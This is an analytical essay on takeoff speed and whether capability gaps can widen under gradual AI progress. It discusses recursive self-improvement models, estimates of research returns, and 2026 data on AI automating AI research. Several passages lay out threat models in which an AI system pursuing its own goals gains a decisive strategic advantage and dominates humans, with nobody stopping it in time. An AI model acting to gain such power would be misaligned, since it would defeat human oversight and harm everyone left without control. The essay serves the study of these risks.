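# Whether capability gaps between AI systems and humans can widen under gradual takeoff

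## The argument and its premises

Writers on the long-term future of artificial intelligence (AI) use *takeoff* to mean the transition from AI roughly as capable as a person to AI far more capable than any person. They have argued for decades about how long this transition would take and whether it would come in jumps. Much of the interest in the question comes from a common view that if AI improves gradually, everybody stays fairly close together in capability, and no AI system gets far enough ahead to dominate humans or other AI systems.

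In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) wrote down the version of the argument he kept hearing. Its premises are that sudden jumps in technology are very rare and that one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. The arrival of advanced AI should therefore look like the Industrial Revolution, with growth spread over many projects and technology passing between them through trade and theft. On this view, some rival will always be only slightly weaker than the frontrunner, and coalitions will form to make up the difference.

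People who hold this view often cite Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. He made a similar case in a guest text for Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Christiano wrote that new technologies usually spread from the people who discover them to everyone else. A small group with a technological edge, he argued, will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world unless its edge is big enough to make up for its size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

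The view is still current. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that very advanced AI could plausibly give its owner a decisive edge over competitors who have only today's AI, but questions whether it would do so against competitors whose AI is only slightly behind. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of public debates about AI risk, records a related argument that without a fast takeoff, society has time to observe the early signs, debate them and respond. The two arguments are separate, because rivals might keep close to the leader while ordinary people and institutions fall far behind all of them.

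### What "gradual" means

A *gradual takeoff*, which many writers call slow or soft, is progress from roughly human-level to far superhuman ability over years, without sudden jumps. In a *fast takeoff*, also called hard, the same progress takes hours to months, and others have almost no time to respond.

"Gradual" can mean either smooth or slow in calendar time, and people have used the word and its synonyms in both senses. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the instalment of the reading guide on Bostrom's chapter about speed, he called the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. A five-year takeoff, which is gradual in the sense just given, is only moderate on his scale.

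Christiano defined a slow takeoff by economic growth. In the definition quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one. At 3% annual growth, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Growth in Christiano's "slow" takeoff therefore speeds up enormously, but it passes through the intermediate rates on the way. He gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Kokotajlo heard him say that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster, which would fit a century of industrial change into one to ten years.

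*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, similarly describes the gradual position as the view that AI will accelerate AI development slightly, then modestly, then dramatically. The review distinguishes this from the view that bottlenecks will limit how fast AI can improve. Unlike people who expect bottlenecks to keep progress slow, Christiano expects it to become very fast, but without a sudden jump.

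A measure based on output can also disagree with a measure of the technology. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into AI-driven production and everything else, and points out that the AI-driven part may be too small to notice until just before it becomes transformative. In a hypothetical example, AI-driven production starts at one hundred-thousandth of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows at 3% a year. After three years, world output is only about 10% higher than at the start, and AI accounts for about 1% of it. In the sixth year, output grows fivefold. No four-year doubling finishes before the first one-year doubling begins, so this is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even though AI-driven production grew at a steady rate and took five years to become about half the economy.

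Continuous progress can be arbitrarily fast. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes discontinuous progress, which requires a step in what AI can do or in how quickly that changes, from fast takeoff, for which a single steep pattern of growth is enough. The usual example is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. An AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French research centre, treats it as the standard picture of a "fast continuous takeoff". Suppose the first doubling of some ability takes four years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first three doublings take seven years and the next three take ten and a half months, with no apparent jump at any point.

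Forecasting models can also predict change that is continuous but fast. In a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson modelled how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He assumed that ability improves continuously with research effort. The model's median estimate was about three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than twelve years. His own best guess was that superintelligence would follow in less than a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous at every millimetre but still very steep.

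Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent defender of fast takeoff, has another objection to arguments from continuity. In a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he granted that one can always find some level at which a process was continuous. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, for example, it was almost critical. But people had built and experimented with nuclear systems before then without getting much power out of them, and he expects AI to have similar thresholds, where a small change in the system changes its effects enormously. Christiano replies that developers will be optimising AI for usefulness all along, so its usefulness should rise smoothly too. The argument that gaps widen under gradual takeoff does not depend on settling this dispute, because it already has this smooth rise as a premise.

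### Gaps, leads and dominance

A *capability gap* is how far apart two agents are in what they can do. It can be measured as a difference, a ratio or a lag in time, and one measure can grow while another stays constant. If two AI systems both double in ability every year and one is a year behind the other, the leader is always twice as capable, but the difference between them doubles every year. If the doublings come faster and faster for both systems while the lag stays at one year, the ratio grows too.

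The lag, or *time lead*, is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. In Grace's summary, Bostrom puts the leads in some historical technology races at a few months to a few years, and adds that if takeoff accelerates, a project that starts just behind the leader could still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

Whether a capability gap matters depends on what its holder can do with it. Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) offers a narrower definition, on which an agent has such an advantage when it has effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. On both definitions, an agent can have the advantage without using it. Kokotajlo, for example, imagines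 a human project that could take over the world but instead helps the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects. If the holder uses the advantage to set up a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve the major problems of global coordination, Bostrom calls the result a *singleton*.

Discussions of takeoff involve two gaps that are easily confused, one between AI systems and humans and the other between the leading AI system and other AI systems. In *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, Alex Mennen (2017) writes that if AIs gain power slowly, several of them might gain a decisive strategic advantage over humans without gaining one over each other. The result would be a balance of power among AIs that excludes humans. Grace notes that all the copies of an AI program together might far surpass the joint efforts of humanity, but the program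 could still fail to dominate anyone, because different parties control different copies and the copies do not act as a unit.

Evidence that AI companies stay close to one another is relevant to the gap between AI systems, but it is of little use for judging the gap between AI systems and humans. The "leader" is sometimes an AI system pursuing its own goals, and sometimes a company or government that has the best system and keeps control of it.

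### From explosion to widening gap

The oldest version of the argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. In the passage that organism.earth reproduces, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would then be an "intelligence explosion" and human intelligence would be "left far behind". Later writers call this loop *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do part or all of the work of producing more capable AI systems. Good's passage predicts an eventual large gap between machines and people but gives no timescale, though the word "explosion" suggests speed.

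The chapter on decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's 2014 book lists several things that could widen the gap between the leading project and the rest, including a faster takeoff, how readily ideas diffuse, and how easy it is to stay ahead once one is far enough ahead. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* takes the speed of takeoff to be his main argument that a superintelligence could gain such an advantage. On that reading, anyone who doubted that takeoff would be fast could feel entitled to drop the conclusion. Grace's guide had already noted that a large gap might come from an abrupt jump or extremely fast progress, but might also come from one project growing consistently faster than the others for a time.

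Over the next few years several writers tried to separate concerns about AI risk from the idea of an intelligence explosion. Victoria Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, complained that sceptics treated every concern about AI as if it depended on Good's scenario. She thought an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but she expected general AI to threaten humanity even if one were impossible. Part of her reason was that governments and academia respond slowly, and might fail to keep up with an AI that reached human or superhuman level over months or even years. Her argument concerns the gap between AI and humans, and doesn't require one AI to pull far ahead of the others.

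Sotala argued in a 2016 post, *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, that a hard takeoff would be sufficient but not necessary for rapidly gaining a decisive strategic advantage. He thought it better to ask which competencies an AI needs, and at what level relative to humans. Mennen added that an AI could achieve such an advantage before any intelligence explosion began if AIs turned out to be better at gaining power than at programming AIs.

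Kokotajlo's essay addressed the gap between projects, where the common view had seemed safest. He accepted Christiano's slogan about a faster Industrial Revolution but argued that there would still be at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, because a leader that hoards its own discoveries while using everybody else's can widen its lead. He called the essay an argument by analogy to historical cases and said he was not very confident in it.

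Similar reasoning appears in current debates, often combined with an assumption of rapid progress. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose adherents hold that once AI systems do all the research on AI, any gap between the leading actor and the others could only grow. They also expect extremely rapid progress at that stage, so the doctrine is not a clean example of dominance under gradual takeoff.

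### The five premises

No one of these writers sets the whole argument out step by step. Put together from their parts, it has five premises:

1. One AI system improves its abilities faster than others, human or machine, improve theirs.
2. The gains stay mostly with that system.
3. Others cannot acquire its abilities as fast as it creates new ones.
4. Greater ability, once the gap is wide enough, gives enough power to dominate.
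5. Nobody stops the system in time.

If all five premises hold, the system ends up with a decisive strategic advantage over the "others" in question. The premises may hold when the others are humans but fail when they are rival AI systems.

The premise about gains staying with the leader and the premise about others acquiring abilities are similar but concern different obstacles. The first concerns secrecy or a refusal to sell, either of which keeps gains with the leader. The second also covers a follower that has full access to the leader's findings but is too slow to use them, as a person might be with a library of proofs that grows faster than anyone can read.

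The common view is best read as denying particular premises. Christiano challenges the premise that gains stay with the leader when he remarks that technologies diffuse throughout the world, and the premise that the leader improves fastest when he compares a small group's research with the whole world's. The prediction that coalitions will counterbalance the frontrunner is a reason to doubt that a more able system could dominate. Those who say that society will have time to observe and respond expect somebody to intervene.

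None of the five premises refers to a fast takeoff. They involve time only by comparing one rate of improvement with another, the rate of learning with the rate of discovery, and when a decisive lead arrives with when a response does. A fast takeoff would make some of the premises much easier to believe, because secrets would have to be kept for only a few weeks and governments would have almost no chance to act. Under a gradual takeoff, secrets would have to be kept for years, and governments would have to go that long without acting.

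## How a lead grows when ability speeds up improvement

The first of the five premises is that one AI system improves its abilities faster than others improve theirs. It could do so simply because its developer has more money or more computers. The more interesting possibility, as in Good's argument, is that being ahead is itself a cause of faster improvement. The usual way to write this feedback down is

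dA/dt = k·A^r

Here A is the system's capability, dA/dt is how fast capability rises, and the constant k sets the general pace. The exponent r, the *returns parameter*, measures how strongly present capability speeds up further improvement.

If r is 1, a system with twice the capability improves twice as fast, so capability grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If r is below 1, doubling capability less than doubles the speed of improvement, so the percentage growth rate falls as capability rises. If r is above 1, doubling capability more than doubles the speed of improvement, so the percentage growth rate keeps rising and, mathematically, capability becomes infinite at a definite date.

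### Two systems on one curve

Suppose two AI systems both obey this equation with k = 0.1 a year. The follower starts at 1.0 and the leader at 1.1, and neither learns anything from the other. After nine years they stand as follows:

| r | Follower | Leader | Ratio | Difference | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.10 | 2.25 | 1.07 | 0.14 | 0.98 years |
| 1 | 2.46 | 2.71 | 1.10 | 0.25 | 0.95 years |
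| 2 | 10 | 110 | 11 | 100 | 0.91 years |

With r = 0.5, the leader's advantage shrinks from 10% to 7%, although the difference between the two systems grows from 0.10 to 0.14. With r = 1, the ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's stays at 1.1. With r = 2, the ratio grows slowly at first, to about 1.2 after five years and 1.8 after eight, then reaches 11 after nine. The leader reaches its asymptote about a month later, and the follower reaches its own at the end of year ten.

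In every row the time lead is the same after nine years as it was on the first day, because in this equation the speed of improvement depends only on capability. Once the follower reaches 1.1, where the leader began, it improves exactly as the leader did. With r = 2 the follower takes 0.91 years to get from 1.0 to 1.1, so it passes every later level 0.91 years after the leader did.

The ratio between the two systems is therefore the factor by which the leader has grown during the last 0.91 years. That factor rises if growth is speeding up, stays constant if growth is steady, and falls if growth is slowing. When progress accelerates, the ratio can therefore widen even though the follower stays eleven months behind. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), counts this kind of widening among the dangers of recursive self-improvement, because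 it would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

Ratios and differences also depend on the scale used to measure capability, and there is no agreed scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which researchers usually rate with Elo scores. Progress has been roughly linear on the Elo scale. But an Elo score is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, which is used to calculate the odds that one player beats another, and on that measure the same progress is exponential. Two programs that stay a fixed number of Elo points apart have a constant difference in Elo but a constant ratio on the basic measure. The time lead avoids this problem because it compares dates, and changing the scale doesn't change the date on which a program first reached a given standard.

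For the time lead itself to grow, the two systems have to differ in something besides their starting points. If r = 1 again, but k is 0.12 for the leader and 0.10 for the follower, then after nine years the ratio is 1.32 and the lead has grown from under one year to 2.75 years. Accelerating returns magnify a lead, but a follower with better resources can still overtake the leader. With r = 2, for example, a follower with k = 0.12 passes a leader with k = 0.10 after about four and a half years.

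A speed-up can also reach both systems on the same date. For example, if both developers rent the same AI research tools, k rises for both. With r = 1, the ratio then stays at 1.1, but doubling k halves the time lead.

### The gap to humans

If the follower is instead a person whose ability stays at 1.0, the gap widens both as a difference and as a ratio. With r = 0.5, the case in which the leading AI's advantage over its rival shrank, the AI is 2.25 times as capable as the person after nine years. With r = 0, which is linear growth, it is twice as capable. Even with r = −1, where getting better makes further improvement slower in absolute terms, it is about 1.7 times as capable. The time lead is undefined, because the person never reaches the AI's level.

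So the first premise requires much less when the "others" are human. The gap would widen even without recursive self-improvement if human engineers steadily made AI systems better. The value of r would then affect how quickly the gap opens but have little effect on whether it opens.

Suppose human ability also rises, by 1% a year. An AI with r = 0.5 grows more and more slowly in percentage terms, and people start to catch up once its growth rate falls below 1%. With the numbers used here, that happens after about 180 years, when the AI is some 17 times as capable as a person. The gap closes sooner only if AI reaches a ceiling not far above human level, or if people improve much faster than they have so far.

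### Where the exponent comes from

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky, the defender of fast takeoff, made an early attempt to treat Good's intelligence explosion quantitatively. The unknown quantity, which he called "returns on cognitive reinvestment", is how much additional ability an AI gains when it uses its abilities to get better algorithms or more hardware. He illustrated this with a pile of uranium, in which each neutron produces some average number of further neutrons. The reaction dies away if that number is below one and grows exponentially if it is above one.

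Yudkowsky then described three positions. On the "fizzle" view, most hard problems demand exponentially more computing for each equal gain in performance, so reinvestment soon yields almost nothing, and a million copies of John von Neumann get only a little more done than one. On the "combustion" view, AI systems take over a growing share of an economy that already reinvests its gains. Growth speeds up gradually, and no single AI has much effect compared with seven billion people. He attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

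The "explosion" view, which Yudkowsky's paper defends, begins from evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it, which suggests that large gains in intelligence don't require exponentially growing effort. Humans also could never reinvest the gains from farming or science in larger or faster brains, whereas an AI could. The evolutionary argument seems weak as evidence about engineering, and Yudkowsky calls the short version incredibly oversimplified. The reinvestment argument is stronger because it gives a reason why past growth driven by human researchers might be a poor guide to growth driven by AI ones.

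Economists have a more explicit model, which goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, build on it. In Ord's notation the central equation is

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A now stands for the quality of AI software, which in practice means its efficiency, or how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is how productive each researcher is.

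The parameter λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. λ is normally lower because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". At λ = 0.5, doubling the workforce speeds progress up by only about 40%.

The parameter β (beta) describes how much harder ideas become to find as the easy ones run out, which economists call "fishing out". Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δ·L^λ·A^(−β). If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate that the same researchers can sustain.

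With a fixed number of human researchers, progress therefore slows. But suppose AI systems do all of the research. The amount of labour is then the number of AI researchers that the available computers can run, which is computing power C multiplied by software efficiency A. Putting L = C·A into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^λ·A^(1−β) = (δ·C^λ)·A^(1+λ−β)

This is the equation from the beginning of the section, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra researchers gained from each improvement more than make up for the greater difficulty of the next one.

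The derivation also expresses k as δ·C^λ, so doubling a project's computing power multiplies its k by 2^λ. This is one way better resources can lengthen a time lead or let a follower eliminate it.

Ord points out that the model describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, because the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since developers could also make their systems smarter. Davidson and colleagues extend the model by linking software to other fields of research and to the economy. Progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth can then be explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns, even if software alone does not. In their simulation, full automation of software research plus 5% automation elsewhere produces an asymptote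 within six years.

### How long each round takes

An asymptote is a feature of the mathematics, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite in reality. Researchers expect the curve to match real progress for a while and then stop matching it. Ord finds that even the idealised models produce an asymptote less often than the standard equation suggests.

In the equation with A^r, every case of faster-than-exponential growth ends in a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that this result depends on the choice of equation. If dA/dt equals A·log(A), for instance, the growth rate keeps rising but capability is finite at every date. In smooth models like these, only a narrow range of cases grows faster than exponentially without reaching an asymptote.

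AI improvement comes in rounds. An AI system designs a successor, someone trains it, and only then can the successor begin on the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time*. If rounds can't be shorter than some minimum, only finitely many fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so capability can't reach infinity in that period, however large the steps become. Growth can have an asymptote, where capability reaches infinity in a finite time, only if the rounds shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into that time. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI systems doing research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings are complete after four years.

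Yudkowsky's example of a uranium pile shows how much the speed of growth depends on the length of each round. In the first controlled chain reaction, at Chicago in 1942, each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average. The reaction doubled every two minutes, and it was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out with a delay. Yudkowsky notes that if the promptly released neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, which is more than a thousand times as fast for the same return on each round.

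The two-system example changes in the same way if each system improves once a year instead of continuously, with r = 2 and k = 0.1 as before. The follower goes from 1.0 to 1.1 in exactly one round, so it is one year behind the leader. After nine years the leader is at 6.1 and the follower at 4.3, a ratio of 1.43 instead of 11. The ratio still rises every year and reaches about 7 after thirteen years, but the systems no longer separate suddenly in year nine.

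At AI companies, the rounds of improvement are long. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a review of the evidence with policy proposals, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say that training a new frontier model can take three months or more. Developers can also improve a model repeatedly after its main training, and these rounds are shorter. Ord mentions even shorter loops, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around itself within seconds, but he expects their gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

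The path that Ord finds plausible has four phases. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human researchers. As AI takes over the work, rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but much faster. Finally, it levels off.

On this path the ratio between two rivals would rise and then fall. Suppose capability doubles every four and a half months at first and the follower is four and a half months behind, so the leader is twice as capable. If the doubling time eventually falls to a tenth of that and the lag is unchanged, the leader is ten doublings ahead, or about a thousand times as capable. The ratio stops growing at that point. When the leader levels off, the follower catches up within months, so the leader's great superiority from an intelligence explosion is temporary unless the two approaches have different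 ceilings. Ord lists limits that depend on the starting system, so different ceilings are possible.

### The case for diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that nobody has given good grounds for expecting acceleration to last. He criticizes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders have offered only a few suggestive remarks.

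Much of Thorstad's case is that ideas are becoming harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs; by the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the semiconductor industry kept up Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity every two years, even though its research productivity fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad says replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking for them.

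He adds that one bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm can run faster and the last tenth can't, the algorithm will never be more than ten times as fast. Physical limits and shortages of materials also slow progress. Exponential increases in computing have so far produced only linear gains in performance in games such as chess and Go, and in protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs.

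Ideas do get harder to find, but the economists' model already includes this "fishing out" as β. The question is whether β is larger than λ, and Moore's law is a surprisingly poor example for Thorstad's argument. Over those 43 years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times, while the research effort needed to keep it doubling rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings. In the model, that implies that λ is about five times β. If better chips had translated directly into more chip researchers, progress would have accelerated sharply. They didn't, and the effort included a lot of capital as well as labour, so the figure is weak evidence about AI software. It does show that ideas can become much harder to find while a growing workforce still sustains progress.

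Ord's remark about Elo scores is a partial reply to the argument from performance, because linear progress in chess ratings is exponential progress in playing strength. The same reply less clearly works for weather forecasts.

Thorstad's most persuasive argument is that strong returns at one time are no evidence that returns stay strong over many orders of magnitude. The argument responds to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had claimed that greater intelligence brings at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers pointed to Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than an average person and helped to create the computer. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the start of the field, when all the easy discoveries were still available. Ord similarly concludes from the mathematics that, without strong assumptions about the form of the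 equation, no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out an explosion.

Everyone in this debate accepts that software improvement must end somewhere, but the limit may be far away. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that between six and sixteen orders of magnitude of efficiency gains remain after AI takes over AI research. If that assumption is roughly right, the gap between two rivals could grow very large before either came near the limit.

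In *Lossy self-improvement*, an early 2026 essay in Interconnects, AI researcher Nathan Lambert agrees that AI models are becoming central to building their successors. But he expects friction to cancel most of the gains, so that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

The first friction is that AI can automate too narrow a range of research. AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best human researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert recalls that automated model design drew enthusiasm during his doctorate but never changed how he worked. The second is that adding agents soon stops helping. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four AI agents, and some can direct thirty or forty, but hardly anyone could think of three or four hundred useful tasks a day. Lambert thinks AI managers would face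 the same limit, especially because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. The third is company politics, because people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing.

In the research model, Lambert's second friction means a low λ. If additional agents contributed nothing, λ would be zero, and with β at about 1 the exponent r would also be zero, which gives the linear growth he predicts. The two systems in the example would then stand at 1.9 and 2.0 after nine years, still 0.1 apart, with the ratio down to about 1.05. On his view, the leading AI does not pull further ahead of other AI systems, but it does keep pulling further ahead of any person whose ability stays the same. Lambert also thinks that AI could soon count as a drop-in replacement for most remote workers.

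His opponents mostly dispute the assumption that AI research will keep depending on human judgement. A reader who replied to one of his earlier posts on Interconnects said that *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by Kokotajlo and others, predicts large speed-ups because it expects AI systems to beat humans at AI research as a whole. If that happens, the shortage of people who can think of three hundred tasks a day no longer matters. But the prediction then depends on AI acquiring the intuition that Lambert considers the core skill of the job, and whether it will can't be determined from any value of λ estimated from human researchers.

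### Estimates of the returns

No AI system does all of its own research yet, so estimates of the returns come from history. If software quality has grown at a steady rate while research effort has also grown, the added effort must have exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In the model, λ times the growth rate of effort then equals β times the growth rate of quality, so λ/β is the growth rate of quality divided by that of effort. According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, this means that if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs behind it, the feedback loop should explode once AI does the research.

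Many authors call this ratio r as well. It is above 1 exactly when the exponent 1 + λ − β is above 1, but in general the two numbers differ.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), estimated the ratio for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration. But the 90% intervals are very wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and only one excludes values below 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the results of an earlier study by Erdil and others as compatible with hyperbolic growth but not conclusive. It also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of AI matching humans at all tasks.

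Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and so an exponent of 1.39. At that exponent, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. They started from a doubling time of four and a half months, a recent estimate of how quickly better software reduces the computing needed for training. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

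Suppose the same figures apply to two projects, and the follower is four and a half months behind when the leader automates its research, so the follower's software is half as good. If the follower takes the same path four and a half months later, the leader's software will be about thirty times as good as the follower's 17 months after the leader automates. Neither project will have made a sudden jump, and the leader will still be four and a half months ahead.

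An average λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. Duplicated work (the "stepping on toes" effect) should keep λ at 1 or below. If λ is set to 1 and the ratio λ/β stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. This modest change shows that the timing depends on more than the ratio that researchers usually report.

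Chan and colleagues list reasons why the true returns could be lower than these estimates. Computing power and research effort grew together over the years studied, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers. Other errors could make the estimates too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill counted as researchers the people who had published papers in a field, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas proved useful. The figures also leave out most improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise the estimated returns. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that many apparent gains in algorithms may be due to better data.

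Another difficulty is that economists have tested these equations on fields that grow by a few per cent a year, and nobody knows how well they hold when the research workforce multiplies within months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes measuring the returns to research outside steady growth in its list of remaining work.

The most serious doubt about the estimates concerns computing power. AI researchers need computers to run experiments, and better software doesn't supply more computers. If experiments and researchers are poor substitutes for each other, a vast AI workforce will spend much of its time waiting for computing power. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* illustrates this with a formula economists use for inputs that can only partly replace each other. On one plausible setting of the formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent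 researchers would make software progress at most about thirty times as fast.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well the two inputs substitute for each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The result depended on how they modeled research. According to Chan and colleagues, the data suggest that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but remains possible if small experiments are informative about large models. Researchers already extrapolate from small models to large ones in some cases, but nobody has shown how far such extrapolation holds.

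According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* on the Effective Altruism Forum, if computing accounts for two-thirds of the research input, the effective returns to labour fall by a factor of about three, to below 1. Dividing the average λ of 1.40 by three and leaving β unchanged lowers the exponent from 1.39 to about 0.46. That is close to the first row of the table, where the leader's relative advantage over its rival slowly shrinks and its advantage over an unchanging human more than doubles in nine years.

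## What has been measured so far

Historical estimates of λ and β cover years when people did nearly all AI research. In 2026, AI companies began publishing figures on how much of that work their models do, and outside researchers began checking how much faster the models were improving as a result.

### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype measure called the R&D Automation Index. Its scale, developed by Epoch AI and described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no person in the loop). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. By Anthropic's account, its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than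 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Anthropic's own model, Claude, then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level, so the figures are self-reported.

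Even if every rating is right, the index doesn't show how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would finish about 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining tasks, or lower, because supervision takes time and the tasks left to people may be the ones that delay everything else.

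The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) are also self-reported and mostly measure activity. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices. Until June, AI agents ran for fewer hours in total than the research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, and not how many researchers the agents could replace. Suppose, generously, that an agent's hour were worth a researcher's hour. OpenAI would then have 4.1 times the research labour of its human staff. If λ were 0.5, this would only double the pace of progress. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to rise less than its activity figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of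 researchers' time and because computing is limited.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July for both short and long tasks. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. This is roughly what we would expect at this stage, while people still choose the problems, if Lambert's account of lossy self-improvement is right. These results are weak evidence about the next stage, because the mix of tasks was changing within months.

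Employees' own estimates of the speed-up are much larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, lists two surveys from 2026. Technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic staff reported roughly a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April. These estimates are weak evidence. A 2025 study of experienced software developers found that AI tools made them less productive. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an Anthropic report, the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR cites its earlier evidence that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

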